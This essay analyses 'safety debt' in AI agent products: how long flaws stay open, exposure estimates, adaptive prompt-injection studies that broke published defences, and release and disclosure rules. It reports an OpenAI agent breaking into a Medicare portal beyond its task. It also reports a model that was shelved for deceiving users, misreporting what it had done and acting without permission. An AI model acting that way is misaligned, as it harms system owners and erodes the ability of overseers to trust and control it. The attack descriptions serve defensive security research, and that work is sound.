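| Contained? | Yes, because 72 hours is more than 18 | No |

The company took on this debt by adding a tool, not by weakening a safeguard. Sculley and colleagues mention a similar problem at the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because of obsolete experimental code. At a steady rate, that is about $10 million a minute, so the firm would have lost roughly $100 million even if it had responded in ten minutes.

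The test's result depends on whether it covers the first victim or everyone at risk. Suppose an attacker sends a malicious email to 1,000 users an hour and wants to reach 100,000. An 18-hour response comes too late for the first victim but spares 82% of the targets. A useful card would state both the harm to one user and the harm the company could still prevent.

The documented repairs took much longer than 18 hours. Even the quickest known fix to a hosted product, Anthropic's "Show Image" button, took 14 days from the report. Switching off the vulnerable feature could be faster, so a card should give that time too. A company can also pass the test by slowing the harm, such as by holding outgoing messages until the user confirms them. But this may not help much, since Claude Code's users approved most such requests.

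### Counting open flaws

The simplest measure of safety debt is the number of known flaws that are still open. Little's law, a result from the study of queues, relates this number to the lags:

open flaws = arrival rate × mean time open

In the study by Shi and colleagues, repaired MCP server flaws stayed open for 37.3 days on average. If a company receives ten reports every 30 days and its flaws stay open that long on average, it has 10/30 × 37.3 ≈ 12 open flaws at a typical moment. With the corrected average of 64 days, which accounts for unrepaired flaws, the number rises to about 21.

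The law holds for a stable queue, where repairs keep up with reports over the long run. If some flaws never get repaired, the queue keeps growing. In the MCP study, 12 of 53 flaws were still open when data collection ended. If the same share of new reports never led to a repair, a company with ten reports every 30 days would gain about 2.3 permanent flaws in that time, or 28 in a year. With about 10 more awaiting an ordinary repair, it would have 37 open flaws after the first year, three times the original estimate.

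A count of open flaws also rises when a company looks harder for them. If hiring more testers doubles the number of reports, the count doubles too unless repairs speed up, even though the product is no worse. A company could keep its count low by discouraging reports. And every flaw adds one to the count, whether it leaks whole mailboxes or a user's network address.

### Adding up exposure

A second measure gives more weight to flaws that are severe, affect many people or stay open for a long time:

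exposure = sum over all flaws of (severity × users × days open)

EchoLeak, a flaw that let attackers steal data through Microsoft 365 Copilot by sending an email, is a good test because it has two published severity scores and a known range for the time from report to fix. The number of affected users is unknown, so the table uses an assumed range of 1 million to 10 million.

| Factor | Low | High | High divided by low |
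|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | 7.5 | 9.3 | 1.2 |
| Days open after the report | 90 | 150 | 1.7 |
| Users (assumed) | 1 million | 10 million | 10 |
| Exposure | 675 million | 13,950 million | 21 |

The highest estimate is 21 times the lowest, mostly because the number of users is uncertain. Microsoft could easily resolve that, because it knows how many people use its service. Outsiders would learn more from a rough user count than from the exact day of the fix.

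The calculation starts from the date the flaw was reported, so it measures the exposure that a faster repair could have prevented. Users were also exposed before Aim Security found the flaw, but EchoLeak's launch-to-fix lag is unknown. For installed products, the calculation should continue after the fix, counting only the users who haven't yet updated.

One weakness of this measure is that multiplying by severity treats a flaw rated 9 as three times as bad as one rated 3. The severity scale was made for ranking flaws, and its points may not be equally spaced. The formula also leaves out how likely an attack is. None of the published cases describes a known theft through EchoLeak, so a flaw can have a large exposure figure but cause little actual harm.

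### The cost of repair

The work needed for repairs is the measure closest to Wallich and Douglas's definition. Engineers already estimate how long tasks will take, so a company could add up those estimates for all its open flaws. For example, a maintainer could measure the debt in MCP servers by the number of working days needed to repair them.

The amount of work depends on which fix the company chooses. A first mitigation for the forged clicks in Claude for Chrome would probably have taken much less work than a complete fix. If the company counts only first mitigations, its debt will look small, but it will have to do more work when researchers find a variant.

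Repair time is also a poor measure of a flaw's danger, since a quick repair may protect millions of mailboxes. It is more useful to divide the exposure a repair would prevent by the working days it would take. Suppose one repair would prevent 600 million units of exposure and take 30 working days, while another would prevent 100 million and take one day. The first flaw is worse, but the second repair prevents five times as much exposure per day of work, so the company should do it first.

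The company pays to fix a flaw, while other people face most of the risk from it. A company that tracks only its own costs therefore has a reason to leave a dangerous flaw open when the repair is expensive.

### How the attacker changes the measurement

Severity scores suit flaws that are either present or absent. Whether a prompt injection succeeds depends partly on chance and on the attacker's skill, which a single score does not capture.

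A company could multiply exposure by the measured success rate of attacks, but that rate can be badly wrong. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaking. For most of these defences, the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. The original tests had mostly used fixed attacks or weak automated ones, whereas Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks, in which the attacker adjusts the attack based on how the defence responds.

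The adaptive attacks came from four methods: adjusting the text using the model's internal calculations, training an attacker model with rewards, having a language model repeatedly rewrite the most successful attempts, and holding a competition with more than 500 people. Attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. MetaSecAlign, a model trained to ignore planted instructions, had a reported attack success rate of 2% on a standard test, and the adaptive attack raised it to 96%. An estimate of expected harm based on the 2% figure would have been 48 times too low.

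The test was deliberately harsh. The attackers had large computing budgets, and some received information that a real attacker might lack, such as a filter's confidence score. The study also tested most defences one at a time, whereas companies usually combine several. But on a selected set of scenarios, the human participants together succeeded in every one, while the automated search succeeded in 69%. Nasr and colleagues conclude that a test can show that a defence is broken but can never prove that it is robust.

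Even a weaker adaptive attack can change the result. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) gave the attacker only a few attempts and told it only whether those attempts succeeded. A filter called PIGuard blocked every fixed attack on an agent running GPT-4o-mini but let through 28% of the adaptive ones. In the harsher test by Nasr and colleagues, PIGuard let through 71%. The tests used different setups, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but they show that the same defence can appear to have no gap, a moderate one or a very large one, depending on the test.

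Newer models resist prompt injection much better, but Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) show in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* how much that resistance depends on the attacker. They ran 16 attacking agents in eight teams that shared notes and their best attempts. In each of 100 scenarios, the attackers had to make a model use a tool unrelated to the user's request. The table gives the share of scenarios in which they succeeded against two Gemini models.

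| Attacker | Attempts allowed | Success against Gemini 3.8 Flash | Success against Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6, 3.7 or 3.8 Flash | 150 | 23% to 27% | 0% to 1% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 150 | 66% | 13% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 320 | 90% | 34% |

Gemini 4 Argon would seem to have almost no gap if it were tested only against the weaker attackers. The stronger attacker found a gap in the same model in a third of the scenarios. Safety debt can therefore grow while a product stays the same, because better attackers become available. A company that records a success rate on a debt card should also record the attacker, the number of attempts and the date, and repeat the test when a stronger attacker appears.

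These rates would not carry over directly to Google's products, because Kurakin and colleagues switched off the defences outside the model and used harmless tool calls as targets. They chose harmless targets to measure whether the model follows planted instructions at all, since a model that follows them might still refuse an obviously harmful one.

### Gaps that nobody knows how to close

The cost of repair is undefined if no repair exists. Training a model to resist prompt injection has made attacks succeed less often but does not yet reliably protect against strong attackers, so a company cannot estimate how much more training would be enough.

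Of the five defences that had almost completely stopped fixed attacks in one of Ma and colleagues' tests, only Progent also withstood adaptive attacks. Progent works outside the model and limits which tools an agent may use, so it does not have to recognise a malicious instruction. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) warns that confidence in defences of this kind is premature, because researchers had mostly tested them against fixed attacks. The result for Progent is encouraging, but the attacker had a small budget.

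Such limits also make agents less useful. Ma and colleagues found that most existing defences are either insecure or reduce the agent's usefulness considerably. Attacks succeeded most often when the user let the content decide what the agent should do, as in a request to do whatever an email asks. A strict limit would block many of these attacks, but it would also prevent much of the delegation that people want agents for.

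A company can always close a security gap by removing the feature, so closing the gap never costs more than the feature is worth to the company and its users. That value sets an upper limit on the debt. It may be very large for an agent that reads email, but the company can estimate it from sales and usage without waiting for a scientific breakthrough.

### Why the sum can be wrong

Some flaws are dangerous only in combination, so their harms can't be added up as if they were separate. The EchoLeak attack had to get past four safeguards in sequence, and properly repairing any one of them might have stopped it. If a company recorded four flaws and added their exposures, it would count the same stolen emails four times.

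Assessing each ability separately could lead to the opposite error, a register that records no debt at all. Kurakin and colleagues point out that listing the files in a folder, encrypting them and deleting the originals are each routine tasks, but together they amount to a ransomware attack. Cleland-Huang and Vierhauser dealt with such dependencies by linking each feature to the safety requirements it relied on. A company could do the same for agents by recording on each gap's card which other gaps would make it worse, although somebody would still have to think of the combination.

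All three measures omit undiscovered flaws. In the drone project, the team had built and tested a way for a person to take control of a drone in flight, and had used it many times. Then a new operator took over with the throttle in the lowest position, and the drone fell 30 metres and broke. The hazard had been there on every earlier flight, but the team recorded it only after the crash. Similarly, the null-byte flaw in Claude Code's sandbox would have added nothing to a public estimate of Anthropic's debt during the 162 days it was open.

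A public competition suggests that many successful attacks on agents remain to be found. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts. The rise should have slowed if participants had been running out of attacks that worked.

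The 8,648 successes overstate the number of separate flaws. Some attack strategies worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on several families of models, so a much smaller number of underlying weaknesses may explain most of the successes. The participants also had more information than most real attackers, including the conversation so far and the exact action they had to cause. The result supports adding an allowance for unknown flaws to any estimate of debt, but it does not establish how large the allowance should be.

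### What a wide range can still decide

Wallich and Douglas reply to such objections that even a wide range can inform a decision. The EchoLeak estimate can do so when it is compared with a much lower exposure. A hypothetical flaw with the maximum severity of 10, open for 150 days in a pilot with 1,000 users (the size of the first Claude for Chrome trial), would have an exposure of 1.5 million units. The lowest estimate for EchoLeak is 450 times as high. If both flaws were equally likely to be exploited and a company could repair only one, the 21-fold range in the EchoLeak estimate would not affect the choice.

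The range is less helpful for comparing EchoLeak with Reprompt, the leak in Copilot Personal. Reprompt was open for 135 days after it was reported, which is within the range for EchoLeak, and its severity and user numbers are at least as uncertain, so either flaw could have had the greater exposure. The estimate is still useful for showing which missing fact matters most, which is again the number of users.

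The reply is weakest for unknown flaws and stronger future attackers, because a range covers only the possibilities somebody has included. Before October 2025, even a generous margin around MetaSecAlign's 2% could have missed 96%. A range based on tests therefore works better as a lower limit. If the known debt is already too high for a release, further uncertainty does not change the decision, but a low figure may only mean that nobody has tried hard enough to break the product.

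## What lag figures would mean for release policy

Lag figures help users only if companies act on them. One way to ensure this is to adopt release rules before a launch date is at stake. A company could publish its lags for each product, block a launch while a known flaw of the same class remains unfixed, and pause new features when the number of unfixed flaws exceeds a set limit. It could also widen access only after a quiet period and require a tested way to switch a feature off. Some of these rules would have delayed past launches by between two weeks and more than seven months.

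### What companies commit to now

The best-known release rules are the frontier safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which mainly address catastrophic risks. Anthropic (2026) describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary framework for such risks. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the original version committed Anthropic to pausing development and deployment if it could not implement adequate safeguards before its models reached the next level of capability. This commitment is a precedent for making a release depend on safety work, but it applied to dangerous capabilities, not ordinary product flaws.

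Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, has sections on industry-wide recommendations, a safety roadmap, risk reports and governance. None of its headings mentions product flaws or repair times, though the text could contain a deadline for fixing them. It is unconfirmed whether OpenAI's or Google's framework has such a deadline.

Anthropic sets deadlines for other companies, aiming to publish serious flaws in their software after 30 days and other flaws after 45. It does not generally apply this policy to reports about its own products. Anthropic stopped the reported attack within 30 days for three of its 11 flaws in the comparison of report-to-fix lags, or four if one uncertain date falls early. Allowing 45 days gives the same result. Judging Anthropic's fixes by the 30-day deadline is slightly unfair, because the deadline is for publication and Anthropic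 may extend it for a vendor that is making progress.

OpenAI held back a release in September 2026, but on a different criterion. According to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, the company confirmed on 28 September that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which was planned for October, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model had fallen short in alignment tests, which check whether a system follows human intentions. According to 杨 (2026), in *消息称 OpenAI 取消发布 AI 模型 GPT‑6.1 Astra*, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done, and continued with tasks without the user's permission.

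The decision shows that a company will cancel a major release because of test results. But alignment tests examine the model's behaviour, while most of the flaws compared here are in the software around it. A model could pass every alignment test and still run in an app that sends private data to an attacker's server.

### Five rules applied to past launches

A rule requiring companies to publish their lags would have let customers compare products, though it would not have directly stopped any launch. For each product, a company could publish the number of reports it received, the ages of those still open, and the median lags to first mitigation and to complete fix. The medians should account for open flaws. For a product with only five or six flaws, the individual lags are more informative than a median.

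The effect of a rule that blocks a launch until a known class of flaw is fixed depends on how the company defines the class. If the class is prompt injection, no agent could launch, because nobody knows how to eliminate it. If the class is one exact attack, the company could pass by blocking a single image address. A practical definition is the path an attack uses, such as images that load automatically from outside addresses. Under that definition, the rule would have stopped OpenAI from opening plugins to all Plus subscribers in May 2023, a month after it learned of the image leak. It would also have stopped Anthropic from launching Claude Cowork with the file-upload leak.

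The rule works better if it covers only new features, not every update. An undated version of Anthropic's bug bounty terms mentions a project to fix flaws that bypass Claude Code's permission requests. Blocking all releases during that project would also have blocked the fixes.

Reliability engineers, who keep online services running, use an error budget. If a team promises that a service will work 99.9% of the time, the service can be down for about 43 minutes in 30 days. A team that uses up those minutes stops adding features and works on reliability. A security budget could limit the combined age of all open security reports to, say, 100 days. That would allow one report to stay open for 100 days, or ten reports for ten days each.

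When OpenAI launched deep research in February 2025, two known ways around its url_safe check had been open for a combined 146 to 230 days. A 100-day budget would have delayed the launch. A ban on launches with an open image flaw might not have delayed it, because deep research leaked data by opening web pages. But fixing url_safe would not have prevented ShadowLeak, since Radware found no comparable check on the pages that deep research opened. A pause gives engineers time to look for such gaps, but they might not find them.

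The budget does not penalise a company simply for receiving many reports. A company that received 30 reports in 60 days and fixed each in three days would have an average of 1.5 open flaws, with a combined age of about two days.

A quiet-period rule would let a product reach more users only after a set time without a new serious security report. A 30-day wait from PromptArmor's demonstration of the Cowork leak on 14 January 2026 would have kept Cowork from Pro subscribers until 13 February. Anthropic gave them access on 16 January. ChatGPT Atlas, which every Mac user could install on the first day, would have had to launch to a smaller group first.

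However, a month without a reported flaw is weak evidence of safety. Suppose researchers find serious flaws in a product at random, once every 60 days on average. The chance of 30 days without a report is then e^(−30/60), or 61%, even if the product has not improved. That chance falls to 5% only after 180 days. In Clark and colleagues' study of ordinary software, the median time to the first publicly reported flaw was 110 days, so most releases would have passed a 30-day test.

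The rule should therefore also require a minimum amount of testing, such as a fixed number of attempts by an attacker who adapts. This minimum is hard to standardise because many agent security problems lack agreed tests, as the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges. Testers also need enough time. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reports that some outside testers now get days instead of weeks to examine a model before release.

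Before launch, the company would test an off switch for the feature, measuring how long it takes to work and checking what else it disables. This would rarely delay a launch, but it could greatly reduce exposure afterwards. OpenAI could have turned off outside images in April 2023 while it built url_safe, though plugin replies would have lost their pictures. Other leak paths are harder to close. Cowork leaked files through an address that it also used itself, so blocking that address might have disabled the whole product. For an installed agent, a switch works only if each copy regularly checks for instructions from the developer.

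The table shows how long some of these rules would have delayed actual launches.

| Launch | Rule | Known problem | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT plugins for all Plus subscribers, May 2023 | No open flaw of the same class | Image leak | 195 to 234 days |
| Custom GPTs, November 2023 | No open flaw of the same class | Image leak | 12 to 50 days |
| ChatGPT memory, February 2024 | 100-day budget | Image leak in the iPhone app | About 7 months |
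| Deep research, February 2025 | 100-day budget | Two ways around url_safe | About 6 months or more |
| Claude Cowork, January 2026 | No open flaw of the same class | File-upload leak | About 34 days, at most 133 |
| Cowork for Pro subscribers, January 2026 | 30-day quiet period | Public demonstration of the leak | 28 days |
| Claude in Chrome, general release, August 2026 | No open flaw of the same class | Forged clicks, if still unfixed | Unknown |

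Except for the quiet period, these delays are based on how long each fix actually took. A blocked launch would have given the company a strong reason to work faster, so the delays would probably have been shorter.

### The Medicare breach and the need for a notice deadline

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a government web portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending and was using it internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models. The flaw was in the government's portal, so OpenAI was like a researcher who finds one in someone else's system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents tabled in parliament to reconstruct what happened next.

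| Event | Date in 2026 | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| The agent breaks into the portal | 19 June | 0 |
| OpenAI has documented the breach internally | By 12 August | 54 |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs the portal | 10 September | 83 |
| Services Australia notices the email | 11 September | 84 |
| Services Australia confirms the flaw | 15 September | 88 |
| The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 19 September | 92 |

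The prime minister dated the breach to 18 June, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026). Time zones probably explain the difference, since the breach happened before dawn in Australia.

A repair deadline would not have helped, because it starts when the owner of the flawed system receives a report. Services Australia was working on repairs within four days of the email, but OpenAI had known about the breach for at least 29 days before sending it. A 72-hour notice rule would have gotten the report to Services Australia by 15 August, 26 days earlier. The rule should also specify who must receive the notice, because OpenAI wrote to an inbox for public tip-offs, where nobody noticed the message for almost 36 hours.

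A notice deadline would not have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI documented the breach, which it found while reviewing billions of past agent runs. The harm may have been limited, since OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records or personal information. None of the five release rules would have applied, because the agent was not a released product. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing company Apollo Research, said on X that external deployment is "no longer the important barrier for harm", Axios reports.

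Australia is planning a notice rule. On 10 November the government accepted 18 recommendations from a review of the Medicare breach. One was to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government also plans a dedicated regulator and "significant penalties".

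### What the EU Cyber Resilience Act requires

Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has set deadlines for manufacturers of some products to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents affecting a product's security. They must report to a national security response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. A vulnerability counts as actively exploited when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it. The deadlines below come from the text of the law on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database.

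| Step | Actively exploited vulnerability | Severe incident |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | 24 hours after the manufacturer becomes aware | 24 hours after the manufacturer becomes aware |
| Fuller notification | 72 hours after the manufacturer becomes aware | 72 hours after the manufacturer becomes aware |
| Final report | 14 days after a fix or mitigation is available | One month after the fuller notification |

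The manufacturer must also inform affected users, but the law doesn't specify within how many hours. If the manufacturer does not tell them in time, the response team may do so. The reporting rules set no deadline for the fix. A company that takes a year to fix an exploited flaw could still submit its final report on time, because the 14-day period for that report starts when a fix or mitigation becomes available.

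Even if the Act had been in force, these duties would have applied to few, if any, of the flaws compared here, because almost all the public evidence comes from researchers' demonstrations. A flaw that only researchers have used does not count as actively exploited, though companies may report it voluntarily. The malicious OpenClaw skills were real attacks, but they appeared months before the duties began.

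Many hosted agents are also outside the Act. According to Addleshaw Goddard's summary, the European Commission's July 2026 guidance includes apps and browser extensions that users install, but generally excludes web applications used only through a browser. Claude Code, Claude in Chrome and the ChatGPT phone apps therefore appear to be covered, while ChatGPT on the web generally is not, so the same flaw could be reportable in one version of a product but not in another.

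According to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), remote processing counts as part of an installed product if the manufacturer designed it or is responsible for it, and the product would lose one of its functions without it. The servers that run Claude for Claude Code probably meet that test. Free open-source software is mostly exempt unless its developer makes money from it in certain ways, so the main duties may not apply to OpenClaw. The guidance is not binding, but Jones Day (2026) expects authorities to consult it.

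Most of the Act's other requirements start on 11 December 2027, and two of them resemble the release rules above. Manufacturers will have to sell products "without known exploitable vulnerabilities", although *Certifying Ghosts* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026) explains that this depends on their own risk assessment. They will also have to fix flaws "without delay" and disclose the ones they have fixed. The disclosure duty could end silent fixes such as the one for the null-byte flaw in Claude Code.

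### Advisories for agent flaws

Aonan Guan wants an advisory for every product whose users were at risk, while Microsoft promises CVEs for hosted services only when a flaw is critical. A stronger rule would require an advisory for every security flaw a company fixes, whether the product is hosted or installed. Each advisory would give the dates of the report, the first mitigation and the complete fix. If the deadline were seven days after the fix, OpenAI would have missed it for both ShadowLeak and ZombieAgent.

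Some security researchers argue that ordinary disclosure does not suit prompt injection. *There Is Nothing Responsible About Disclosure Of Every Successful Prompt Injection* compares malicious prompts to malware and points out that nobody calls malware "fixed" just because one file's fingerprint is on a blocklist. On this view, successful prompts demonstrate a risk in the product's design, and keeping them private prevents customers from making an informed choice.

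This is convincing for the model's general tendency to follow planted instructions, where a measured success rate would be more informative to users than a CVE for one blocked prompt. But the same essay accepts private disclosure for faults in an agent's architecture, which include most of the flaws compared here. When Microsoft removes a relay that can send data to an attacker, an advisory can accurately describe which path was closed and when.

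Publishing an attack prompt immediately can help attackers if the prompt depends on a path that is still open. Publishing the EchoLeak email in January 2025, for example, would have given them a working method months before Microsoft's fix. Researchers could publish the prompts that show a model's general weakness and withhold the ones that reveal an open path.

### How companies could game the targets

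Any target for lag gives a company a reason to improve the figure instead of the product, and one easy way to do that is to reject reports. Anthropic fixed the first flaw in its Git server 15 days after accepting the report, but 93 days after receiving it. A count of accepted reports would also have missed the flaw in OpenAI's log page until OpenAI reopened the case that Bugcrowd had closed.

Companies need to reject some reports. Anthropic's bounty terms let it close false or theoretical reports from scanners and AI systems, and they require a working demonstration. To limit abuse, the lag should start when the company first receives a report, even if it rejects the report and later accepts it. The company should also publish how many reports it rejected and how many of those it reopened. Researchers can check these figures against their own records.

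A deadline can also encourage superficial fixes, since blocking one demonstrated attack is usually quicker than fixing the underlying weakness. Researchers got around at least five of the 30 fixes in the sample. If a variant of the attack still works, the lag should keep counting from the original report. Comet's fix after two days would then count as a lag of at least 26 days. Measuring lag this way requires somebody to test the fixes, and few researchers now publish such tests.

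Another objection is that disclosing flaws can make a vendor look insecure, as OpenClaw's long list of advisories shows. If publication is voluntary, companies that hide their flaws have an advantage. Requiring every vendor to publish would reduce this problem, as would comparing lags instead of the number of advisories. The Cyber Resilience Act also usefully provides that reporting a flaw does not in itself increase a company's liability.

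### Delay, discovery and faster attackers

Keeping plugins from most subscribers for more than six months would have been hard to justify if the harm was as small as the lack of known thefts suggests. But a rule can restrict a feature without stopping the whole product. For example, OpenAI could have released plugins on schedule but loaded outside images only when the user clicked. It could also allow exceptions to the rule if a named executive approves each one and the company later publishes the reason.

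Some flaws appear only after many people start using a product. Within two days of the Atlas launch, for example, users had posted attacks that got past OpenAI's safeguards. This is a good reason to release a product early to a small group. It does not justify launching with a flaw the company already knows about, or expanding access quickly, since a few thousand users may find the same flaws as a few million.

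AI has shortened the time attackers need, which makes every deadline more demanding. Mayoral-Vilches cites an analysis of 3,549 pairs of flaws and exploits that found the median time to exploitation fell from 771 days in 2018 to 5.3 days in 2023 and zero in 2025. The share of flaws with an exploit on or before the day of disclosure rose from 19% to 54%. The analysis excludes flaws with no known exploit, and Mayoral-Vilches works for a company that develops AI security tools. Even so, the trend is steep enough that a 90-day target looks slow.

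Faster attackers also make it riskier to publish information about open flaws. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a developer whose AI agents found a flaw from a rough idea of what it involved, well before a public patch existed. An announcement that Cowork had one open flaw in its network rules might have been enough to help attackers find it. Companies could avoid this by publishing only the number and ages of open flaws across a whole product, and giving the details after the fix.

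Secrecy matters much less once a fix is out, because attackers can work out the flaw from an installed product's update. Users of a hosted product don't have to install the fix, so the company can publish an advisory as soon as the attack path is fully closed, unless other companies' products have the same flaw. While a flaw is still open, only one of the five rules, switching the feature off, can protect users within hours.
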